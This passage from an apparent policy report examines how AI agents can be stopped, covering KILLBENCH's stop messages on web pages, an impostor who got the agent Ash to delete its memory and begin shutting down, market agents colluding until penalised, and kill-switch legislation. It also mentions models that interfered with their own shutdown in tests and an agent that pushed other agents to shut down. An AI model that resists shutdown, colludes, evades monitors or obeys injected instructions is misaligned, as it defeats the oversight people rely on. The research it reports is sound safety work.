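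Records are another weakness. Nobody can require an OpenClaw owner to keep a log of what the agent read and why it acted, whereas US brokers must report every order to a central database. Moltbook has only the posts and comments. About 39% of the comments Li collected had no author's name. Li suspects that the platform posted them automatically or that someone was trying to hide who was responsible, but a fault in the data collection could also explain the missing names.

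Moltbook differs most from the exchanges when the operator orders a halt. Traders' programs can't trade on an exchange that has halted, but Moltbook's agents can still send emails or run programs on their owners' computers if Moltbook halts.

### New owner, new terms

On 10 March 2026, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it was acquiring Moltbook. It did not disclose the price, according to DW (2026). Schlicht and Parr joined Meta's AI laboratory.

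Moltbook's original terms made agents "responsible for the content they post" and owners responsible for monitoring them. Making agents responsible meant little, since software can't pay compensation. Within days of the acquisition, new terms made users fully responsible for their agents and set a minimum age of 13, according to Digital Today. AiNews adds that users are also responsible for what their agents fail to do.

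Claw Times reports that Moltbook also cancelled older keys until each owner accepted the new terms and passed a check that they were human. Such a check makes extra accounts harder to create, but it doesn't necessarily reveal who the owner is, and the new terms are hard to enforce against an owner nobody can identify.

Agents and their owners can also move to other platforms. In October 2026, a new forum for agents called The Collectives presented itself as a better alternative to "Moltbook (Meta)", according to the news site ClawBeat. A ban from Moltbook would not by itself keep an agent off the new forum.

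## Tests of external stops and a count of what ended past incidents

Like Moltbook, a firm dealing with somebody else's agent can refuse its requests but can't switch it off. Researchers have begun to test whether an outsider can halt such an agent anyway, and whether penalties and automatic pauses can restrain groups of agents. Perez reviewed past incidents to see what, if anything, ended them.

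### A stop written into a web page

Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested whether a message on a website could make a visiting agent give up its task. Their benchmark, KILLBENCH, first appeared in November 2025 and now covers newer models. Whoever runs a website can post such a message without access to the agent's model.

The agents received 550 harmful requests, such as collecting people's contact details, writing divisive posts or scanning a site for security weaknesses. Lee and colleagues worded the requests using ten known tricks for getting past a model's safety training, and ran everything on test websites cut off from real ones. They used four kinds of agent:

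- a standard agent that reads text
- an agent that also reads images
- an agent with advance instructions to ignore any stop signal on a page
- an agent built on a model whose safety training somebody had removed

The first three kinds each ran on Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6, and the last on a modified version of Qwen3.5.

The success rate is the share of agents that quit as soon as they read the message, before doing anything harmful, excluding agents that had already refused the request. If 40 of 100 agents refuse at the start and 30 of the other 60 quit on reading the message, the rate is 50%. Lee and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 agents 250 harmless tasks. Without the message, the agents completed 78.7% of them.

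| Message on the page | Harmful agents that quit, on average | Harmless tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard, a text found by automated search that leads the model to judge its task illegitimate | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| A handwritten command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| A legal warning that cites computer-misuse laws | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A computed string of characters meant to trigger a refusal | 3.7% | 48.4% |

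Stop rates varied widely around the averages. AutoGuard stopped 98% of the image-reading agents that ran on Grok-4.3. The average stop rate across all four messages was 46% for GPT-5.2 but only 9% for Gemma4. The legal warning had almost no effect on the model without safety training, but AutoGuard stopped that model 39% of the time.

The messages that stopped harmful agents also stopped most of the harmless ones. A shop that put the handwritten command on its order page would turn away nearly every customer who uses an agent. Lee and colleagues suggest using such messages only where an agent could do the most damage, such as payment pages and bulk downloads, though harmless agents would still fail there.

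These rates are probably higher than a real website would achieve. The test always put the message on the second page the agent visited and made sure the agent received it, whereas a real agent might skip that page or cut it short. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once and tested only agents that browse the web. Some agents may also have quit for other reasons. When AutoGuard stopped a standard agent, the agent mentioned the message in its written reasoning in 20% to 94% of cases, depending on the model.

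### If the owner wants the agent to continue

The 98% result came from an agent whose owner had taken no precautions. When the agents had instructions to ignore stop signals, AutoGuard's average success rate fell to 16% and the handwritten command's to 8%. An owner could also choose a model that rarely responds to such messages, or use software that removes them before the model reads the page.

A text stop is therefore more promising against an agent that is causing harm by accident or whose owner has stopped paying attention. It may let a stranger halt the agent, but not reliably. A supplier that wants to keep out another firm's agent would do better to reject its orders or cancel its account, since neither depends on how the agent responds to a message.

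This kind of stop also conflicts with ordinary security. The message works like a prompt injection, the technique strangers used against agents on Moltbook. Developers want their agents to ignore instructions planted in web pages, and as they get better at ensuring this, text stops will work less often. Lee and colleagues regard the messages as a stopgap until websites have an authenticated channel for telling agents what they may not do.

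### A stop command from the wrong person

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent that Perez cites came to obey a stranger posing as its owner. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to mislead a group of OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual machines. One agent, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris.

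Another researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and gave Ash orders. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent user number had not changed and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash could not see the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity.

Ash deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and reassigned administrative access as the impostor asked. Shapira and colleagues write in their summary that it also obeyed an order to shut down, but in their screenshot caption they write only that it began preparing to. This was one agent on one platform, so it doesn't show how often such a trick works, but an attacker who knew of this weakness could have disabled Ash whenever they liked.

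Ash could have checked the user number in the new channel too. Whether it did so depended on what was in the conversation, which is a poor basis for a security check. A separate program should therefore check every stop command before the model is involved. The program would need to confirm four things:

- The command carries a digital signature from somebody on a list of people who may stop this agent.
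- It names the agent and the activity to stop.
- That person's authority covers this particular stop.
- The command is recent and nobody has used it before, so that a thief can't record a genuine one and send it again.

With such a check, the warehouse manager in the glove example could be allowed to put one order on hold but not to shut down the supplier's sales agent. Perez also wants the stop mechanism to be independent of the agent, so that the agent cannot disable the mechanism or decide for itself whether a valid command applies.

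Anyone may press the stop button beside an escalator, but a strict signature check would prevent a stranger who spots a real danger from stopping an agent, because they would have no key. A firm could reserve full shutdown for signed commands and let unsigned warnings alert a member of staff or trigger a short pause that is easy to undo. Somebody could still cause disruption by repeatedly sending false warnings.

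An agent's promise to stop is not enough either. In another test, a researcher pressed Ash to leave the Discord server. Ash agreed and said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered whenever somebody new addressed it because it had no way to block incoming messages. In a third test, Ash agreed to follow a shared set of rules that a researcher could edit. The researcher added a "security test day", and Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. An agent that takes stop commands from the wrong person can therefore pass them on to other agents.

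### Written rules and enforced penalties

Some harm arises from how agents respond to one another, as with the petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software. Stopping one agent may not help, so the alternative is to make the harmful behaviour unprofitable. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Institutional AI*, using a simulated market where two AI agents each ran a firm.

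Both firms could make the same two products. Each round, the agents chose how much of each to produce, and a product's price fell as its total output rose. Economists call this a Cournot market. The agents could not send each other messages, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits. They could collude by dividing the market, with each firm concentrating on one product and leaving the other to its rival to keep prices high.

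Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions forbade it but nobody enforced the ban. In the third, a program without a language model checked production and market shares for signs of collusion. The program first warned a firm, then fined it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and as a last resort suspended it from the market. The rules were public, a permanent log recorded every penalty, and firms could regain good standing by competing again.

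The penalties rest on a simple condition for deterrence:

*p* × *S* ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for one round, *p* is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, and *S* is the expected cost of that penalty. If collusion earns an extra $300 a round and the program catches it half the time, the penalty must be at least $600.

The experiment ran GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash against themselves and each other, with 90 runs per condition. A score from 0 to 4 measured how far the firms had divided the market compared with what independent competition would produce.

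| Condition | Average score | Runs with strong or severe collusion (3 or 4) | Runs with severe collusion (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 3.10 | 71.1% | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 68.9% | 44.4% |
| Enforced penalties | 1.82 | 24.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and two GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more under the ban than without it. Enforcement reduced the average score in all six combinations of models. The reduction was 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rules and 1.21 compared with the written ban, both large effects by the usual conventions.

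Publishing the penalties did not deter most agents. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. The agents seem to have changed their behaviour mainly after the program started penalising them, typically around the fifth round.

The experiment tested three measures together: fines, a public log and notices telling agents their status in every round. It can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The program also penalised much the same patterns that the researchers used to score collusion. Agents may therefore have learned to avoid those patterns while keeping prices high in other ways. Average total profit was about 16% lower than with no rules, but fines may explain part of that, so it is not clear how much customers would have gained.

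Enforcement was also unusually easy because the program could monitor everything the two firms produced, take money from them directly and set their output to zero. A marketplace could do something similar if its members paid a deposit and traded only there, but nobody could collect the fine on the open internet.

### Pausing hundreds of agents

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested automatic pauses in a simulated stock market. They first asked GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash what they would do in 108 market situations, half of which included an unsourced headline about an accounting investigation. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. In nearly all of these sales, the model sold its whole holding. Wang and Saxena then simulated up to 800 agents that bought and sold as often as the models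 had.

With 400 agents, the fake headline made the price fall by an average of about 9.6%, although the company's value had not changed. A version of the US limit up-limit down rule never paused trading in 300 runs. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the permitted band fell along with the price.

A quicker circuit breaker worked much better. It froze new orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell in one minute by more than three times its normal variation. This reduced the fall from about 9.6% to 1.1%. The freeze ran outside the models, so it didn't wait for agents that took four minutes over each decision.

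The quicker breaker also interrupted trading when nothing was wrong. In a calm hour, it halted a market of 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times and a market of 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times. Raising the threshold to five times the normal variation reduced these averages to 1.5 and 0.2.

What an agent does when it reaches a limit also matters. For the trading agents that Wang and Saxena tested, the safe state was to keep their shares and do nothing. A rule that barred an agent from trading once it had lost 3%, combined with a cap on its holding, greatly reduced how much agents worsened price falls that had started elsewhere. With a stop-loss, which sells the holding at the same 3% point, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits.

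The simulated agents followed fixed probabilities, so they couldn't learn to sell early when they expected a freeze, as some investors may do before a stock-market halt. In a real market, a broker could freeze its own customers' orders without help from their agents, but other brokers would have to do the same for the freeze to cover everyone.

Pauses are less useful against malicious instructions that copy themselves between agents. In a simulation in *AgentWorm* (2026), periodic clean-ups alone left 37 to 58% of agents infected, and agents had to be isolated to contain the outbreak. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists revoking credentials and dividing networks among the steps that can halt such an outbreak before anyone fully understands it.

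### What ended 1,213 reported incidents

Perez looked at how harmful systems have been stopped in practice, using the May 2026 edition of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. Perez used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop the method and excluded another 187 because AI was only incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended as follows:

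| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation's decision, such as Microsoft withdrawing its chatbot Tay in 2016 | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency, such as the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 | 58 | 24% |
| A court order, such as the one that halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022 | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
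| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 13% |

Built-in technical stops, the closest to the popular idea of a kill switch, were the rarest. A stop had to interrupt the system's use, so a later apology, repair or lawsuit did not count. The distinction is not always clear. For example, Perez counted Uber's suspension of self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but not a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots days after one hit a child.

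Perez also asked why the other 972 systems kept running. In 340 cases, somebody had a usable stop but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place. In 506 of these, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal authority to require its use. In the remaining 126, somebody would have had to build the technology.

For agentic systems the pattern was reversed: legal authority was missing in 5 cases and technology in 30. But of those 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents, which is too few to conclude much about agents that buy gloves or negotiate freight rates. Perez had not planned this comparison and describes it as exploratory.

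The figure of 506 depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads through online platforms. Perez treated these as cases of missing legal authority because nobody had a duty to remove the material. One of the two AI coders cited this rule in its reasoning for 331 of the 506 cases. Someone who thinks the main problem is the lack of a reliable filter would call many of these cases technical.

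Those coders were Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each read the database's summary of an incident and up to eight reports about it, without seeing the other's answers. Two coders will sometimes agree by chance, especially when most incidents fall into one category. The statistic Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce.

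| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Was AI central to the harm? | 91% | 0.47 |
| What stopped the system, if anything? | 80% | 0.46 |
| Would a stop have been feasible? | 60% | 0.32 |

Perez settled some disagreements between the models personally and others by fixed rules, and decided the rest against the study's own argument. Perez also reviewed 24 cases on which the models agreed, chosen mostly because they were difficult, and changed five. The firmest result is the share of incidents without a stop, which was 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically.

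The reasons a stop was absent are less certain. If a company could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so, one coder might say that a stop was available but unused, and another that the authority to require it was missing. The models disagreed on this distinction in 273 of the 972 cases.

The database also contains only reported incidents. A company that stops an agent before it does damage has little reason to tell anyone, so the records probably understate how often stops succeed. A deepfake of a politician is much more likely to be recorded than a mistaken order between two firms. The 80% figure therefore describes publicly reported harms, and a given company's chance of stopping its own agent may be quite different.

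### From the laboratory to a real emergency

Researchers can run the same task with and without a stop to see whether the stop changed the outcome and how much useful work it interrupted. Incident records rarely allow this comparison, because nobody can replay the event with a better control. Perez's count of 632 stops that were possible but absent is based on judgements about what might have worked.

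Unlike the experiments, the incident records show whether people noticed the problem and whether anyone had the authority and willingness to act. KILLBENCH delivers its message automatically, and the programs in the two simulated markets never have to find the right person to call. At Hugging Face and Knight Capital, much of the damage occurred because staff didn't connect or act on the warnings they had.

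Tests and incident counts can also give different impressions of how common a problem is. Some models released by 2025 interfered with their own shutdown in laboratory tests, but Perez found that only two of the 1,213 incidents resembled such resistance.

Firms whose agents deal with one another could learn more by rehearsing a stop together, as US stock exchanges test their market-wide halt. The glove buyer, supplier and carrier might place a dummy order on a Friday evening and ask the warehouse manager to stop it. They could then time how long each agent, sub-agent and truck booking takes to halt, including the time spent reaching someone at the supplier by phone.

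## Government shutdown orders: the June 2026 model withdrawal and the kill-switch bills

On 12 June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. According to DW, Fable 5 was widely available to the public, while Anthropic mostly limited Mythos 5 to organisations it had vetted. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers on the day of the order, and they returned on 1 July.

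Government agencies had stopped harmful systems before, and their orders make up 58 of the 241 stops in Perez's count. An order to a model provider can affect more organisations than most orders do, because many may be running agents on the same model.

### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. *The Captured Exception*, a commentary, describes a one-page letter from the Commerce Secretary that required an individual export licence before any foreign national could use either model.

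Anthropic could not carry out the order as written. It had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A provider may know which company holds an account without knowing the nationality of each employee who uses it, or of each customer who talks to the company's agent. Anthropic could therefore be sure of excluding every foreigner only by cutting off all users.

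The same problem would arise with other orders that single out a group of users, because a provider can't limit a stop to that group unless it can identify the group's members. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls to check users' nationality. Such checks would make a future stop more precise, but companies would have to collect more personal data from people who had done nothing wrong.

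### The reasons for the order and Anthropic's objections

The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. Roll Call reports that the method came from researchers at Amazon.

Anthropic had seen a demonstration and thought it minor. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. It turned up a few simple, known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Roll Call gave a more worrying description, reporting that the method also let the model demonstrate how to exploit vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders had little basis for judging who was right.

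More broadly, Anthropic objected to the standard of proof, arguing that no leading developer could release anything new if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model. It doubted that any provider could prevent every narrow jailbreak. Before launching Fable 5, it had spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

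Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. In an essay for Lawfare, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that the government had enormous power over advanced models but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

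### What the withdrawal meant for agents

An agent using Fable 5 that Friday evening lost its model mid-task. Its owner could switch to one of Anthropic's older models, which the directive did not cover, or to another provider. The disruption was probably limited because the two withdrawn models were only three days old, and few companies would have had time to build anything important around them. Withdrawing a model that businesses had relied on for a year would be much more disruptive.

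The withdrawal also showed that a provider can cut off a model in every organisation that uses it. Anthropic did this with two models without having to find any agents or their owners. By contrast, Moltbook could not stop its members' agents from working elsewhere, and Hugging Face could not stop the agents that had broken into its servers.

Withdrawing a model could stop harmful agents only by stopping harmless ones too. Suppose that 20,000 companies run agents on one model and agents at ten of them begin placing fraudulent orders. Withdrawing the model interrupts the other 19,990 companies, which have done nothing wrong. It also doesn't cancel the fraudulent orders that the agents have already sent.

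A withdrawal also might not keep the ten agents idle. Many companies want their software to switch automatically to another model when the first one fails, so that a hospital or warehouse isn't left without service. The same arrangement would let a harmful agent keep working after its model was withdrawn. To stop the agent, a government would also have to issue an order to the second provider or to the company running the agent.

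### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives. News reports linked the bill's introduction to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier that its agents were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. But the bill's text is dated 13 July, before anyone had connected the intrusion with OpenAI.

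The bill covers AI systems developed using computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A lawyer at Reed Smith, interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, expects few companies to reach that revenue figure. A manufacturer that uses an AI purchasing agent would almost certainly fall outside the bill.

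The Homeland Security Secretary would write the detailed rules through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and could change the definitions every year. Each company would need the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

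The third ability matters most to uninvolved companies, because it would let a provider cut off the ten fraudulent agents and leave the other 19,990 running. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving dependent operations to a backup system, but would not have to adopt any of them.

### When the Secretary could order a stop

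The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Before doing so, the Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Any of four events would count:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
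- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a mechanism meant to monitor it or shut it down.
- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes the emergency power as one for catastrophic harm, but only the second trigger requires anyone to suffer harm. The fourth trigger could be very broad. The bill gives serious examples, such as a system obtaining its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but the trigger isn't limited to them. An agent that misunderstands a request and books the wrong flight might also be said to pursue a goal nobody intended. A court would probably expect something more serious, and the Secretary's action would have to be proportionate to the incident.

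All four triggers exclude "red-teaming or other structured testing". This would make the Hugging Face case difficult, because the attack began during a test. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied, and the Secretary could reply that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in such an environment, but it does not define "other structured testing".

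After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity data, warn the people who operate or use the system as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check the company's compliance, visiting the site if necessary. These checks would be useful because a company may mistakenly believe it has stopped everything. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI needed ten days to find all the versions of its models it wanted to turn off.

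### Appeals, penalties and the bill's progress

A company that disagreed with an order would still have to obey it during an appeal. The company would have 48 hours, including weekends, to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

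Only the company that received the order could use these procedures. A hospital whose agents had stopped working would have no right under the bill to ask for an exception, even though it would know far more than the model provider about how the stop was affecting its patients.

The bill sets two maximum penalties, which may be why reports of the amount differ. A company could owe up to $2 million a day for lacking the required shutdown capability or breaking another general rule, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, 25 days of penalties would total $500 million, the minimum yearly revenue that brings a company under the bill.

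However, a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company that tried to obey an order and found that its switch didn't work might pay nothing. Thirty days is a long time to allow for repairing an emergency device, given that Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

The bill has not become law. *AI Kill Switch Act*, an entry on the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, lists it as H.R. 9917 and in committee. In November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described it as a proposal. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again.

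### Other proposals for a kill switch

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which is probably S. 5417. It would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch that the developer, rather than the government, would activate. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it, according to the Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

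Paul feared that an open-ended requirement would affect everything from search engines to software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. He also complained that fellow Republicans had "no appetite" for doing anything about AI, according to WFMD's *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

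The recent proposals listed by Feldgoise and colleagues also include a bill from Representative Kean and an executive order that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued on 18 September. The order is meant to speed up independent oversight and advance the creation of a kill switch. Governors' orders generally direct state agencies, so California would probably need further legislation to make private companies install a switch.

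South Korea has an emergency-shutdown provision, while the UK government has refused to adopt a kill-switch power. The American order in June still affected users in both countries, because Anthropic withdrew its models worldwide.

The June directive and the two most prominent US bills differ mainly in who decides and what that person has to show:

| Measure | Who may order a stop | On what evidence | What stops | How operation resumes |
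|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive | Commerce Department | A national-security concern, which the letter did not explain | Foreign nationals' use of two models; in practice, everyone's | An individual licence, or a decision to lift the order |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | A finding that a covered incident has occurred | Anything from one account to a whole system | No set procedure; the company may appeal |
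| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's own judgement | An advanced model sold in the United States | Presumably when the developer decides |

Binding rules on stopping AI are still unusual. Perez examined forty governance instruments and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop a system. The EU's AI Act, one of the better-known laws on the subject, requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems. Governments can also use powers that were not designed for AI, as the Commerce Department did in June, so they can do more than the few dedicated rules provide for. The scarcity of dedicated rules suggests that companies will often have to guess which power a government might use and what evidence it would need.

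TechTarget reports that some companies are not waiting for legislation and have begun to put clauses resembling a kill switch into their contracts with AI vendors. Such a clause can give a customer the right to require its own vendor to stop. It gives the customer no control over the agents of the companies it trades with, unless those companies agree to a similar clause.

### The case for a legal power

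Supporters argue that the law should guarantee a shutdown ability that many people assume already exists. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law ensures the developers of the most powerful models can shut them down when they malfunction or escape human control. In Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors add that providers would have to be able to throttle a dangerous system as well as turn it off.

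OpenAI's ten-day search supports this argument. A company that had to maintain and report on a shutdown capability would have a strong reason to keep a current list of every running version of its models. It would be better to discover a missing version during an inspection than during an emergency.

The case for giving a government the final decision is that people who have a usable stop do not always use it, as happened in 340 of the incidents that Perez studied. Kennedy's bill would probably change little in such cases, because the company that failed to act would still be in charge. Under Lieu and Moran's bill, an official could overrule a company that was reluctant to interrupt a profitable service, but the official would still have to learn of the problem in time and be willing to act.

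Some supporters also see a statute as a restraint on the government. Part of Anthropic's complaint in June was that it had no published rule to follow and no clear way to contest the decision, and the bill would provide both. The jailbreak that Anthropic described might not count as a covered incident under the bill, since the model was carrying out a user's request and Anthropic knew of no harmful result.

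But the bill amends only the Homeland Security Act and does not limit the Commerce Department's use of export controls. If the facts didn't fit the definition of a covered incident, the government could still send another letter like the one in June. To prevent this, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to order such a stop, or restrict the older power as well.

### Abuse, disruption and delay

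Klaassen and Frazier warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have not made clear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified.

An official could use a shutdown power to threaten a company's main product because the company holds certain political views or refused a government contract. Under the bill, the same Secretary would decide whether an incident had occurred, issue the order and hear the first appeal. The Secretary would have to act proportionately and report to Congress, and the company could go to court. These safeguards would make abuse riskier for the official, but the company could lose many of its customers before a court ruled.

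The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article, argues that forcing companies to install kill switches would bring about the disaster they are meant to prevent. This could happen if, for example, a criminal or hostile government seized the switch. Under the bill, the company would carry out each of the Secretary's orders itself. To do so, it would need tools that could turn off its models quickly, and an intruder who gained control of those tools could also turn the models off.

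Paul's example of prescription software illustrates a more ordinary problem, which is that a justified stop can interrupt essential work. Lieu and Moran's bill deals with this better than a simple off switch would, because it allows partial measures and requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. However, the provider may not know which customers run hospitals or power stations, and those customers may not know which of their suppliers use the model. A register of critical uses would help, but it would soon go out of date.

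Finally, an order may come too late. The bill allows one only after an incident has occurred, and a company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. An attack as quick as the one on Hugging Face could be over well before then. An attempt to evade monitoring or shutdown would justify an order before anyone was hurt, but someone would have to detect the attempt first, and the company could still take 15 days to report it.

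Under the bill, DW points out, the government would also depend on the company whose system had gone wrong. DW notes a concern that future models might learn to bypass a kill switch. Heavy fines can make a company more cooperative, but they don't help if its staff cannot find or control the system.

### Three providers and no covered incident

The bill's damage threshold works best when one company's system causes the whole loss. Suppose a false report of a glove shortage appears online, and AI purchasing agents at 300 manufacturers order far too many gloves in response. Providers A, B and C each supply the model for 100 of the agents. Each manufacturer loses $800,000, for a total of $240 million.

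Each provider's model is involved in losses of $80 million, below the $100 million threshold. The bill defines an incident by the conduct of a single covered technology and has no rule for adding up the losses from several. A government lawyer might argue that each provider's agents helped push up the price for everyone, and so contributed to the whole $240 million, but that would be hard to prove within hours.

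The other triggers don't apply either. No agent resisted a shutdown or concealed anything, and each was trying to keep the factory supplied, as its owner wanted. The scenario is invented, but a shared reaction like this is plausible. In Wang and Saxena's tests, models from three companies usually sold a share when they saw the same unsourced headline.

Even if the Secretary had authority to act, an order to provider A would leave 200 agents buying. The Secretary would need to issue three orders, and provider C would be exempt if it earned less than $500 million from its model. Nobody would be responsible for noticing the total, because a provider must report only incidents that meet the definition.

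Congress could let the Secretary combine losses from several systems and impose the same temporary limit on all the providers involved. This would require a measure of the agents' combined behaviour, similar to the share index that triggers a halt on every US exchange. The limit would also disrupt many other uses of each provider's model besides buying gloves. It would be less damaging for the glove suppliers to hold unusually large orders until a person at the buyer confirmed them, and they could do this without a government order.

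### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because the model ran as a service under its control. Other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. These developers can take down the original files and close their own services, but they cannot turn off copies on other people's machines.

Hugging Face's investigation shows why some users want this independence. After its staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran themselves, no provider could refuse their requests or have stopped the model if someone had used it to attack another company.

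The AI Kill Switch Act does not resolve this problem. A developer that only offered weights for download might not count as a covered company, because the definition refers to hosted services and similar means of access. A cloud company that hosted the model might count, but only if it earned $500 million from it. The bill addresses how a developer releases its weights only as one of the factors the Secretary must consider when updating the definitions.

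Changing the definition to include every developer of downloadable models would make somebody legally responsible, but it wouldn't create a working switch. The government would have to find the computers running the copies, some of them abroad, and get their owners, cloud hosts or network operators to act. People can also modify a model after downloading it, so a shutdown mechanism the developer built in might not survive.

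Feldgoise and colleagues similarly argue that blocking an account or internet address may be enough to deal with a criminal who uses a commercial model, but an agent that escapes without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader interventions. The organisations responsible for those interventions would have to coordinate. A law that gives orders mainly to large model providers would reach only some of those organisations.

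Shutdown orders could encourage companies to use downloadable models. A company that lost access to Fable 5 in June might keep a downloaded model in reserve so that no government could interrupt its agents again. This would be a sensible precaution for a hospital, but it would make a future shutdown at the provider less effective.

### Starting again

US stock exchanges know in advance how long a market-wide halt will last and how each share will reopen. Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no comparable information on 12 June to help them decide whether to wait or spend the weekend moving their agents to another model. Roll Call reports that the Commerce Department lifted its controls later in June and that Anthropic made the models available again. Tom's Hardware gives the dates as 30 June and 1 July.

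The AI Kill Switch Act would leave customers in much the same position. An order under the bill has no expiry date, and the Secretary does not have to say what the company must fix before it can restart. The company could win an appeal by showing that the original order was wrong, but the bill provides no separate way to lift a justified order once the company has repaired the fault.

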